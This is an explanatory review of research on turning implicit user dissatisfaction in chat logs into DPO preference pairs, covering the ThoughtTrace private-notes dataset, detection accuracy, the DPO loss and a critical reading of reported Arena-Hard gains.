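# Implicit user dissatisfaction as an alignment signal: from unspoken reactions to preference pairs

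## How a conversation becomes preference data

Implicit user dissatisfaction is evidence, other than a rating, that a person disliked a chat assistant's reply. Examples include a correction, a rephrased request, or a long pause. Several research groups have tried to turn such evidence into training data for language models. This data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains one prompt and two replies, with the better reply marked "chosen" and the worse one marked "rejected". Training on many pairs makes a model more likely to produce replies like the chosen ones and less likely to produce replies like the rejected ones.

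Developers ordinarily get preference pairs by having paid annotators or another language model read two replies and pick one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators are expensive and that their tastes may differ from those of users. A model that grades other models can also pass its own biases on to them. Implicit signals come instead from the person who needed the answer, but that person has usually seen only one reply, so someone has to supply the other.

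### Four kinds of signal

Suppose a woman spills red wine on a wool rug and asks an assistant how to get the stain out. The assistant gives her a nine-step guide to cleaning carpets in general that calls for a specialist cleaning fluid, and she doesn't like the answer.

A user might give explicit feedback, a deliberate rating, by pressing the thumbs-down button. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes three forms of explicit feedback in ChatGPT's interface in May 2023: a thumb up or down, a text box that opened after the thumb, and, for users who had asked for a new reply, a question about whether it was better, worse or the same. A year later, the interface sometimes showed two replies side by side and asked the user to choose. That choice gives a preference pair directly, whereas a thumb rates only one reply and needs a second to compare it with.

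More probably she types another message: "Can I do this with things I already have in the kitchen?" This implies that the first answer was no use to her, though nothing in it is negative. Public chat logs contain many messages like this. Most studies in this field use WildChat, a corpus of real conversations with ChatGPT whose larger release, WildChat-1M, holds over a million. Another corpus, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds about a million real conversations with chat models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It classified 26.51% as renewed attempts at an earlier request that carry some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise or satisfaction. The larger class includes messages that merely add a detail, so not every message in it is a complaint. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition and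 still finds more dissatisfaction than satisfaction, with dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations in a labelled set drawn from WildChat and satisfaction in 5%.

Some of what she thinks never reaches the assistant. Suppose she had agreed to keep private notes during the conversation and wrote, "Far too long, and is any of this safe on wool?" In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected notes of this kind, which they call thoughts, and found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in them, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. The rug example suggests that the content may differ too, since her message is about ingredients and her note is about length and safety. A rewriter given only the message might well produce a nine-step answer that uses vinegar.

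The last kind of evidence is her behaviour. She may scroll up and down, rest the cursor on step four, ask for the reply again without changing a word, or close the window. Behaviour requires no extra effort from the user, and a server or browser can log it continuously, but it is hard to interpret. A cursor resting on step four may mean confusion, interest or distraction. Some behavioural measures also fit chat badly. Companies that sell code completion track how often programmers accept a suggestion, but in a conversation there is often nothing to accept, as Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) observe in *Reading Between the Lines*. They found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones, which makes length a possible sign of trouble. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*,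 combined behaviour and text. They used the length of the user's answer, its sentiment and the user's later reactions to estimate the quality of a social chatbot's reply.

### Why explicit ratings are scarce

Researchers infer dissatisfaction from conversations because few users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The best count of these ratings comes from Google, where Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs, from March to May 2025, from a chat assistant in the company's own code editor. Their sample of 372 developers had some 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totaling about 36,000 turns. The developers rated around 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of the conversations. Automatic sentiment analysis of their messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, roughly 7% negative and 1% positive.

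Nam and colleagues' explanation is that a person in the middle of a task has no reason to stop and grade the tool, but does have a reason to send a follow-up, which may get a better answer. This would also explain why users rarely praise the assistant, since thanking it gets them nothing further.

Some users also don't give feedback because they don't know they can. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and of the 78 who had never used the feedback features, 34.6% said they had not known about them, the most common reason given. Difficulty seems to matter little, at least to people who do rate, since 95.1% of them found it easy. The survey can't be used to estimate how common rating is, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback, and they say the sample doesn't represent any wider group. Wang and colleagues cite a general rate of 1–3% of users,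 but they did not measure it. They add that the people who do rate often hold extreme opinions, so a larger set of ratings would still be skewed.

### From a complaint to a pair

The procedure that most of this work follows, with variations, is close to the one in *WildFeedback*:

1. Detect the dissatisfaction. A language model reads the user's messages, usually against a written list of signs, and gives some of them a dissatisfaction label (DSAT).
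2. Cut the conversation just before the disliked reply. Everything up to that point becomes the prompt.
3. Keep the disliked reply as the rejected one.
4. Obtain a better reply to the same prompt and mark it as chosen. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, then write a new reply with that summary among its instructions.
5. Train the model on the pairs.

Detection already misses a good deal of dissatisfaction, because a user who leaves after one bad answer writes no further message for a detector to read. Jin and colleagues' ThoughtTrace study found that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and over 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one request and one reply. Detectors also make mistakes. At Google, the sentiment model kept mistaking pasted error logs for anger, and the researchers had to add a step that separated the user's own words from machine output.

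In the rug example, the prompt is the woman's question about wine on wool, the rejected reply is the nine-step guide, and the chosen reply is a short one that uses cold water and vinegar. The writer of the chosen reply knew about the kitchen from her second message, but the model in training does not see that message because it comes after the cut. The model therefore has to learn to give the better answer before anyone complains. This is the aim when the complaint reveals a fault the model could have avoided from the first message alone, such as advice that ignores the wool. When the complaint adds a new wish, however, the pair teaches the model to guess, and the guess may be wrong for the next person with a stained rug, who may own a suitable cleaning fluid.

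The third step also has exceptions. In one version of their data, Shi and colleagues had the policy (the model being trained) write both replies, one without the summary of the user's wishes and one with it. This makes the data on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own outputs, but the rejected reply is no longer the one the user disliked.

### The DPO loss

Nearly all of these studies train with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score replies based on people's choices between them. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate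 reward model is unnecessary.

Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form, and rearranging it gives the reward of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

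The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Only the model's own probabilities remain. They enter through the log-ratio $h(y)$, which measures how far training has moved the probability of a reply:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

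The loss then compares the log-ratios of the two replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") reply and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the reply $y$ after the prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply.
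- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, hence the name log-ratio. The log-ratio is positive if the reply is more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Each update on a pair pushes the policy towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

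Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios for the rug pair are 0. Suppose some training raises the log-ratio to +2 for the short answer, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers it to −1 for the nine-step guide, making it about 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$. The weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.043$. The last row of the table shows the same pair much further into training.

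| Stage | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| After some training | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| Much later | +20 | −10 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The push weakens slowly at first. A sevenfold rise in the chosen reply's probability, together with the fall in the other's, reduces the weight by only about 15%. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin of 0.3, even though the chosen reply would have become less likely than it was at the start.

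### What the loss takes for granted

The formula has no term for whether $y_w$ is better than $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues assume a dataset in which people have compared two replies and stated a preference. That assumption usually fails for data from complaints. The woman rejected the nine-step guide, but she never saw the short answer, and someone else decided that she would have liked it more. If that decision is wrong, the formula trains the model just as strongly in the wrong direction.

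Shi and colleagues tested how often the chosen replies matched what users wanted. For 500 sampled pairs, they gave a judging model a summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. The chosen replies from GPT-4 met those wishes in over 70% of cases, while those from three smaller models did so in only about half. They discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed the check but kept all of GPT-4's, including those that failed. The judge was also GPT-4, and language models used as judges are known to favour long replies and their own replies.

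The pair also omits the reason for the preference. If the short answer is also better organised, friendlier in tone and written by a stronger model, the update reinforces all of these differences together, and nothing in the pair indicates that the complaint was about ingredients. Standard DPO also doesn't account for how distinguishable the two replies are, so a pair in which the rewrite fixes a useless answer enters the loss in the same form as one in which it only moves a comma. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) singles out this limitation.

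### Three questions for every case

A model can improve after training on complaints for reasons largely unrelated to them. To find out how much the user contributed, it helps to check where the dissatisfaction label and the better reply came from, and which control the researchers used to measure the gain.

A dissatisfaction label can come from the user, through a button or a private note, or from a language model that infers it from her next message. The two can differ. When Nam and colleagues checked their sentiment labels by hand, the automatic label matched the human one in 75% of cases, and in 85% of the negative ones. That is respectable for an off-the-shelf method, but it still mislabels some contented users as dissatisfied. Even a correct label records only the user's perception; they also note that a user can be frustrated by a correct reply she does not understand.

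If GPT-4 writes the chosen replies and a much smaller model trains on them, any gain is hard to attribute to user complaints, because the smaller model is learning from a stronger teacher and might have learned as much without the complaints. Wang and colleagues avoid this by sampling the chosen replies from the model being trained. In the Meta study, Jin and colleagues likewise had a Llama model rewrite its own replies.

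A comparison with the untrained model mixes the effect of the user's signal with the effects of the choice of prompts, the filtering, the rewriter's skill and the DPO training. The Meta study includes a much more informative control, a rewrite from scratch. The same model answers the same prompts again without seeing its earlier reply or the user's feedback, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Any advantage the feedback-guided version has over this control comes from the feedback.

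Researchers mostly take these measurements on public benchmarks, where a language model called an LLM judge stands in for the user and scores replies or picks the better of two. The scores therefore reflect how good replies are in general, which is not quite the same as whether the person who complained would now be satisfied. Three benchmarks recur. Arena-Hard tests instruction-following and yields a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. Jin and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and human preference. AlpacaEval 2 also yields a win rate, along with a length-controlled version that corrects statistically for reply length. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users in five categories, from creative writing to coding. Its requests come from WildChat, so a model trained on WildChat complaints is tested on requests from much the same kind of user.

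## ThoughtTrace: what users thought and did not say

To find out how much dissatisfaction a user's messages reveal, researchers need a separate record of what the user thought. ThoughtTrace, a dataset released in May 2026, provides one. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people hold 2,155 conversations with 20 chat models and write 10,174 private notes, called thoughts, as they went. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report slightly higher counts of 2,206 conversations and 10,556 thoughts.

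### How a session worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each did two ten-minute tasks. They chose the tasks themselves, which could be anything from daily life that they wanted AI to help with, such as planning, learning or making a decision. They could start a new conversation at any time. After each task, they described what they had done and what they had expected from the assistant.

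Each participant talked to one model without knowing which it was. The models ranged from the strongest of the time, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to small ones such as GPT-4o mini. Under each message they sent, participants could add reasons, which explain why they sent it. Under each reply, they could add reactions, which record how they judged it. The assistant never received these notes. Participants could attach several notes to a message, or none, and could keep writing notes after the ten minutes had run out.

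About three quarters of the notes have between 4 and 20 tokens, whereas the median reply has 561. At least 40% of the dataset's 17,058 messages have no note, so the lack of a reaction to a reply doesn't show that the user was satisfied.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the method with a traveller who is flying to Brazil for a conference in April and asks what to prepare. Privately, the traveller is asking because they have little experience of international travel and worry about forgetting something important. The assistant lists a passport, visas, tickets, currency and clothing. The traveller's reaction is that the list is a helpful start but is too generic and cluttered, and overlooks the conference. Their next message asks for a checklist in three parts: before departure, packing, and after landing.

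The assistant receives the complaint about clutter indirectly, as a request for structure. It never receives the complaint about the conference, so a rewriter who saw only the next message would probably miss that complaint, as in the rug example.

### What the notes contain

GPT-5.4 sorted each note into one of seven types of reason or five types of reaction.

| Note | Type | What the user expresses | Share |
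|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Task motivation and goal | The need behind the request | 36.9% |
| Reason | Task continuation | A wish to refine or go deeper into the same task | 21.4% |
| Reason | Context and constraints | Circumstances or preferences that limit the answer | 13.1% |
| Reason | Content expectation | What the answer should contain, and in what detail | 11.5% |
| Reason | Social and others | Greetings, thanks, remarks about the chat | 11.1% |
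| Reason | Style expectation | Format, tone or organisation | 5.0% |
| Reason | Task reorientation | A change of objective | 1.0% |
| Reaction | Explicit affirmation | The reply met expectations | 72.2% |
| Reaction | Content relevance | Something is missing or irrelevant | 11.9% |
| Reaction | Presentation style | Poor wording, tone or structure | 6.4% |
| Reaction | Scope fit | Too long, too short, too broad or too detailed | 6.1% |
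| Reaction | Partial satisfaction | Good, with a small change wanted | 3.4% |

Users were mostly pleased. Jin and colleagues count three types of reaction as dissatisfaction (content relevance, presentation style and scope fit), and together these make up 24.4% of reactions. About half of them concern content, and the rest concern how the assistant wrote the reply or how much it wrote. A reader can easily put up with faults of style or length while using the answer, so users may be least likely to mention them.

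The classifier could assign only one type to each note. The traveller's reaction includes complaints about both presentation and content, and the paper gives it both labels as an example, but the statistics count a note like this under only one type. The shares therefore describe the main complaint in each note and understate how often users had the others.

Satisfaction also varied by model, though not in order of capability. Affirmation made up about 55% of reactions to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its users complained about scope more than those of any other model. Affirmation exceeded 80% for Gemma 4 26B and MiniMax M2.7, neither of which was among the strongest models in the set. The ranking is weak evidence about the models because each of these three had only 35 to 50 participants, and each participant used only one model.

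### Why the messages hide it

GPT-5.4 also labelled how each user message related to the user's previous one. In 57.0% of user messages, the person was extending or deepening the task. Another 25.2% opened a conversation, 12.5% were completely new requests, and 2.3% were variations on the earlier task. Only 2.9% were re-attempts, in which the user tries again or corrects something. Leaving out the opening messages, which have no earlier reply to complain about, raises this to about 4%. (The much higher figure for WildChat in the previous section comes from a broader category.)

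Users disliked about a quarter of the replies they commented on but rarely went back to the request. When Jin and colleagues matched each reaction with the message that followed it, they found that users mostly extended the task, whatever they had thought of the reply. One participant asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant supplied one and added nutrition advice, cardio guidance and a list of tips. In a private note, the participant complained that they had asked for none of these extras. But in the next message, they asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 kcal, a figure within the range given in the unwanted nutrition section. Someone reading only the log would conclude that the participant had welcomed the nutrition advice.

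Jin and colleagues explain the gap by economy of effort, much as Nam and colleagues explained the scarcity of ratings at Google.

However, the labels lean towards satisfaction. GPT-5.4 saw the two user messages but not the reply between them, and its instructions defined an extension as a sign that the previous reply had been useful but incomplete. An annoyed user who moves on to the next step therefore gets the same label as a happy one. Jin and colleagues take the small number of re-attempts to suggest that users rarely need to retry their requests, but their own reaction data point to many unhappy users who carried on anyway.

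Reactions at the end of a conversation are even harder to detect, because no later message can reveal them. Affirmation rose from 67% of reactions in the early part of conversations to 79% in the final part, perhaps because people stop once they have what they want. About a fifth of the final reactions still fell short of full approval.

### Do the notes add information?

A private note is only worth collecting if it contains something that the conversation doesn't. Jin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

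ThoughtTrace first used GPT-5.4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how much of a user's thought their message conveyed. Messages averaged 3.22 for the reason behind them, where a 3 means that some of the thought comes through but its core does not. They averaged 2.00 for the reaction to the preceding reply, where a 2 means a vague or incidental connection. The reaction average covers all reactions, and most are praise, which people seldom put into their next request, so it doesn't show how much of a complaint gets through.

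A related test applied a simple classifier to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The classifier distinguished reactions from the messages that followed them with a score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For pairs of consecutive user messages, the score was 0.721. But a comment on a reply and a request for a new one are different kinds of text, so a classifier could separate them by form alone, even if they concerned the same fault.

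In the more informative guessing test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, three of the leading models of spring 2026, read a conversation and wrote one sentence guessing the user's thought. For reactions, they could also read the user's next message if there was one. A different model scored how well each guess matched the user's real note, from 1 to 5. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, so reactions were harder to guess even with the next message. Gemini did best on both, with 3.02 for reasons and 2.87 for reactions.

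Sometimes that message led the models to the wrong prediction. One participant asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, received a recipe that used microwaveable rice, and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 predicted that the recipe had partly disappointed them, but in their private note they were delighted with the detail and the nutritional figures. With the workout plan, Gemini made the opposite mistake, predicting that the annoyed participant was satisfied. If a developer built preference pairs from these predictions, the recipe would be labelled as a rejected reply even though the participant loved it, and the padded workout plan would go uncorrected.

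The judge compared whole sentences, so a model could correctly guess that a user was unhappy and still get a low score of 2 because it named the wrong fault. Knowing that the user was unhappy is enough to choose which replies to reject, but the developer also needs to know the fault to write a better reply.

Finally, the three models predicted the user's next message, either from the conversation alone or with the notes added. A judge scored each prediction's similarity to the real message from 0 to 100. The notes raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14.2 points, and the other two gained 6 to 7. In one conversation, a user who had asked about activities in Paris got a long five-day itinerary and called it overwhelming in a private note. Without the note, two models predicted that the user would give details such as their interests and the trip's length or dates,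 and the third predicted a question about when to go and for how long. With the note, all three predicted a request for a short list, and the user asked for the top three things to do.

Jin and colleagues ran this test only on notes that a language model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for how much they added to what the conversation already showed. The gain from an average note is probably smaller. Even the improved score is not far above 25, which means minimal overlap on the judge's scale. Accurate notes can also make predictions worse. A piano learner complained privately about too many bullet points but never raised it, and all three models predicted the next message in that conversation better without the notes.

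### What a product can infer without asking

Most chat services can't ask their users to annotate every reply, so they would have to infer the thoughts from the conversation. Stronger models have come out since the guessing test, and one later result on the same data looks better. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B infer users' reasons in 1,000 ThoughtTrace conversations. Its guesses averaged 3.65 out of 5, and 60.9% scored 4 or 5.

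This doesn't establish that newer models infer users' thoughts better. Su and colleagues used a different judge, and their prompt let the model offer several reasons with explanations, which gave it more chances to include the right answer than the single sentence Jin and colleagues allowed. Su and colleagues also tested only reasons, not the reactions that identify a disliked reply.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether dissatisfaction with a reply can be detected from the user's next message. It used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed a disappointing reply. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disappointing reply, averaged over stricter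 and looser detector settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method, a small language model trained on part of the data, scored about 33%.

The same small model scored 32% when it was given only the assistant's reply, without the user's next message, so that message added almost nothing to its score. GPT-5.1's score fell to around 20% when it was given the reply as well as the message. Saito and colleagues trace one of its false alarms to a programmer who had simply moved on to another function. Some complaints look like ordinary follow-ups. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, was dissatisfied, and wrote "5 more". Detectors that look for unusual messages missed this complaint because the wording had hardly changed, but a classifier that was given both requests identified it correctly. The dataset is small and GPT-5.1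 is now an old model, so these scores are only a rough guide to what current models can detect.

Language models predict a user's satisfaction somewhat better when they have information about that user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies from Chinese planning conversations, each rated from 1 to 5 by the person who received it. Scores from language models that had no information about the person correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 when a model also had a summary of the person's ratings and complaints from other tasks. A much simpler method that reused the person's past scores reached 0.33, so a good part of the improvement may come from knowing how generously someone rates. Both methods need a stock of past ratings, which few users of ordinary products provide.

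A service that treats inferred reactions as real will therefore miss many replies that dissatisfied users and flag many that did not. It would be more careful to pay a small panel of users for private notes, and use those notes to measure how often the detector is wrong before training on its labels for everyone else.

### How far to trust the notes

The notes also have weaknesses, some of which come from the instructions. The tutorial told participants that a reaction should include where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and the text box repeated the request. The tutorial also said that the researchers would evaluate the quality of the notes. This gives paid participants a reason to come up with an opinion of a reply when they don't have one. The 24.4% is therefore the rate of dissatisfaction among people who had been asked to look for it, and the rate in ordinary use could well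 be lower.

Writing down a thought can change it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. They have studied it in think-aloud experiments, in which people voice their thoughts while doing a task. The standard instruction is to say whatever comes to mind without explaining it, because explaining takes extra mental work and can change how a person does the task. ThoughtTrace asks for explanations at every step. Jin and colleagues call reactivity well established but cite no studies of it. They expect that participants adopted clearer intentions and stronger preferences than they otherwise would have, since these are easier to put into words. They describe the notes as reported thoughts, which may differ from what participants thought at the time.

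Reactivity could also affect the messages and so distort any comparison between messages and notes. Participants who have just vented in a private note may feel less need to complain to the assistant, which would make their messages less informative than usual. Or writing the note may sharpen the complaint, so that they state it more clearly in the next message. A control group without the note buttons would have shown which effect is larger, but everyone in the study had them.

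Participants could write notes at any point, even after the clock stopped, so some reactions may date from after they had seen later and better replies. Each note has its own timestamp, so researchers can separate notes written promptly from those written late.

The notes also include only what people noticed and could express. A user may lose patience with an assistant's tone without realising it, and so write nothing about it. Someone who has to give a reason may offer a plausible one instead of the real one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems and advise treating the notes only as a record of conscious reasoning.

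Recruitment matters more for the conversations themselves than for the content of the notes. The participants were mostly under 35, educated to degree level and frequent users of AI, which Jin and colleagues consider typical of people who use such tools often. But they were also paid to fill a ten-minute slot. The median conversation has eight messages, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Jin and colleagues present this length as a strength of the data, and it gives them more follow-ups to study, but some of the messages may be there only because participants had time left and thought of something else to ask. The tutorial's example task was planning a trip, and travel became one of the most common topics, at 9.0%.

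### Consent and permitted uses

An institutional review board approved the study. Participants were told that it was meant to investigate how people interact with AI chatbots, and they agreed to a text with four points: they had to be at least 18, they could decline to answer any question, they could withdraw at any time, and the researchers would not receive their personal information. The text did not cover publishing the conversations or training models on them, both of which Jin and colleagues later did.

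The published data contain no names, email addresses or other contact details, and include only broad demographics, such as age range and country. The text people typed is harder to anonymize. Conversations about health, relationships and money can contain identifying details, and the private notes add motives and worries that participants chose not to tell the assistant.

The dataset card, a document that accompanies the data, rules out trying to identify participants, building systems that exploit inferred mental states for manipulation or surveillance, and treating the notes as a complete record of what people were thinking. But the CC-BY-4.0 licence allows anyone who gives credit to reuse the data for any purpose, including commercial ones. Compliance with the card therefore depends largely on the goodwill of whoever downloads the data.

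## ThoughtTrace: training a model on private reactions

A private note shows which reply the user disliked and often why, which is most of what a preference pair needs. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the replies that participants complained about in their notes, then trained a small model to prefer the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, this model scored 4.5 percentage points higher than one trained on complaints in the participants' messages. Jin and colleagues conclude that thoughts contain richer training signals than messages, which may be right, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the notes from several others.

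### From a note to a pair

The thought-guided pipeline starts with 1,985 conversations of 2 to 20 messages each, about 90% of the dataset. It selects every reaction with one of the three dissatisfaction labels: content relevance, presentation style or scope fit. The full dataset has 1,435 such reactions, with 701 about content, 376 about presentation and 358 about scope.

Jin and colleagues then dropped any note shorter than six words, so that the rewriter would have enough information. This rule probably removes complaints about length more often than other complaints. Their labelling instructions give "Way too detailed" and "Too long" as typical scope complaints, and the filter would discard both. It would also discard a note from a user with anxiety, who wrote of the assistant, "It always ask me questions". The training data included 1,000 notes, about a tenth of those in the dataset.

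For each of these notes, GPT-5.4 received the conversation up to the disliked reply, the reply, the label with a short description, and the note. It had to return a single revised reply that addressed the complaint. This thought-guided rewrite became the chosen reply in the pair.

The message-guided pipeline finds disliked replies without the notes. GPT-5.4 read each reply together with the user's next message and answered "dissatisfied" or "satisfied". When it answered "dissatisfied" and the message had at least six words, it rewrote the reply with instructions to anticipate that message, so that the user would have had no need to push back. The same 1,985 conversations yielded 450 preference pairs this way. Jin and colleagues also applied the pipeline to WildChat conversations in random order until they had 1,000 pairs, which took 4,669 conversations.

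Part of the difference between 1,000 and 450 comes from replies that the message-guided pipeline cannot catch. It misses the last reply in a conversation because no message follows it. Many users also disliked a reply but carried on. After a complaint about scope, 84% of the next messages extended the task, and only about 10% were re-attempts.

The 450 pairs may also include replies that users liked. When GPT-5.4 labelled how each message related to the one before, it found only 262 re-attempts in the whole dataset. Many of the messages it called "dissatisfied" must therefore have had a milder label in that labelling, such as an extension of the task. The participants' own reactions could show how many of these users were actually unhappy, but Jin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

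### The traveller's pair

The table compares how the two pipelines treat the conversation with the traveller going to a conference in Brazil. Jin and colleagues don't publish a rewrite for this conversation, so the chosen replies are invented, but they follow the instructions GPT-5.4 received.

| Part of the pair | Thought-guided | Message-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The traveller is flying to Brazil for a conference in April and asks what to prepare | The same |
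| Rejected reply | A general list: passport, visas, tickets, hotel, currency, clothing | The same |
| What GPT-5.4 sees in addition | A label, such as content relevance, and the note: a helpful start, but generic and cluttered, and it misses the conference | The next message, which asks for a checklist divided into before departure, packing and after landing |
| Chosen reply (invented) | A short list for a conference trip: registration, a letter of invitation, slides saved offline, smart clothes and a plug adapter, with travel documents in one line | A checklist under three headings, with much the same items as before and a few for arrival, such as getting local currency |

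The model in training never sees the third row. It learns to give the chosen reply to the traveller's opening question alone.

The thought-guided pair is useful here because its chosen reply takes into account the conference, which the traveller had mentioned and the assistant had ignored. The message-guided reply is tidier than the original but could easily ignore the conference too. The message-guided pipeline might not even produce a pair, because a request for a checklist contains no complaint and GPT-5.4 could reasonably classify it as "satisfied".

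### The results

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on each of the three sets. They call it the base model, but only in the sense that DPO starts from it. Qwen describes it as post-trained, meaning that it has already had training beyond learning to predict text.

Jin and colleagues used the same settings for every training run, with batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They held back a tenth of the pairs to decide when to stop early.

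They tested the models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The style-controlled win rate corrects for features such as length and formatting.

| Training data | Pairs | Win rate (%) | Style-controlled win rate (%) | Style-controlled gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-4B) | – | 24.6 | 22.5 | – |
| WildChat, messages | 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 19.0 |
| ThoughtTrace, messages | 450 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 21.1 |
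| ThoughtTrace, thoughts | 1,000 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 25.6 |

Jin and colleagues write the largest gain as "+25.6%", meaning 25.6 percentage points. The win rate more than doubled. The notation is easy to misread because their introduction puts it beside a relative gain of 41.7% in predicting users' messages.

Most of the 25.6-point gain doesn't come from private notes. Training on messages from WildChat gives 19.0 points. Switching to messages from ThoughtTrace adds 2.1, and using the notes from the same conversations adds the last 4.5. Only these 4.5 points, less than a fifth of the total, are evidence that the notes are better than the messages.

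Style probably explains little of the improvement, since the gains are slightly larger after correcting for it. The correction does seem to stop a model from winning by being wordy. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports style-controlled scores for several variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ordinary version scored 33.2, while the detailed, heavily formatted and chatty versions scored between 27 and 29.

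Chance is harder to rule out. Jin and colleagues report one figure for each model, without a confidence interval. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and if each were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 48% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two independent win rates would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because all the models answered the same prompts. Even so, the 4.5-point gap is only suggestive, and the 2.1-point gap, which they attribute to the higher quality of their conversations, could easily be noise. Several training runs per dataset with different random seeds, and confidence intervals across prompts, would show whether either gap is reliable.

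The 98.6% correlation with human preference that Jin and colleagues cite doesn't settle this. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports 98.6% as the agreement between Arena-Hard and human voters on the order of 20 leading models, and 96.7% as the rank correlation. Its judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which was no longer available to Jin and colleagues. A benchmark can also put 20 different models in nearly the right order and still fail to distinguish two versions of one model that differ by a few points.

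### More pairs or better guidance

The thought-guided model beat the message-guided model by 4.5 points, but it trained on 1,000 pairs and the message-guided model on 450. It could also have had more than twice as many updates. With a tenth of the pairs held out, 20 epochs allow roughly 280 updates on 1,000 pairs and about 130 on 450. The actual numbers are unclear because Jin and colleagues don't say when each run stopped.

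ThoughtTrace uses sets of unequal size on purpose. It argues that a fair comparison starts from identical conversations and uses every preference pair each signal yields. Notes reveal more dissatisfaction than messages do. This is one of the advantages the comparison was meant to measure, and cutting the thought-guided set to 450 pairs would have removed it.

This is a sensible way to decide whether notes are worth having for a fixed set of conversations. But it can't support the paper's more specific explanation, that thoughts contain richer information about how to revise a reply. The same 4.5-point difference could appear if the notes only identified more bad replies and GPT-5.4 rewrote them no better than it would have from the messages.

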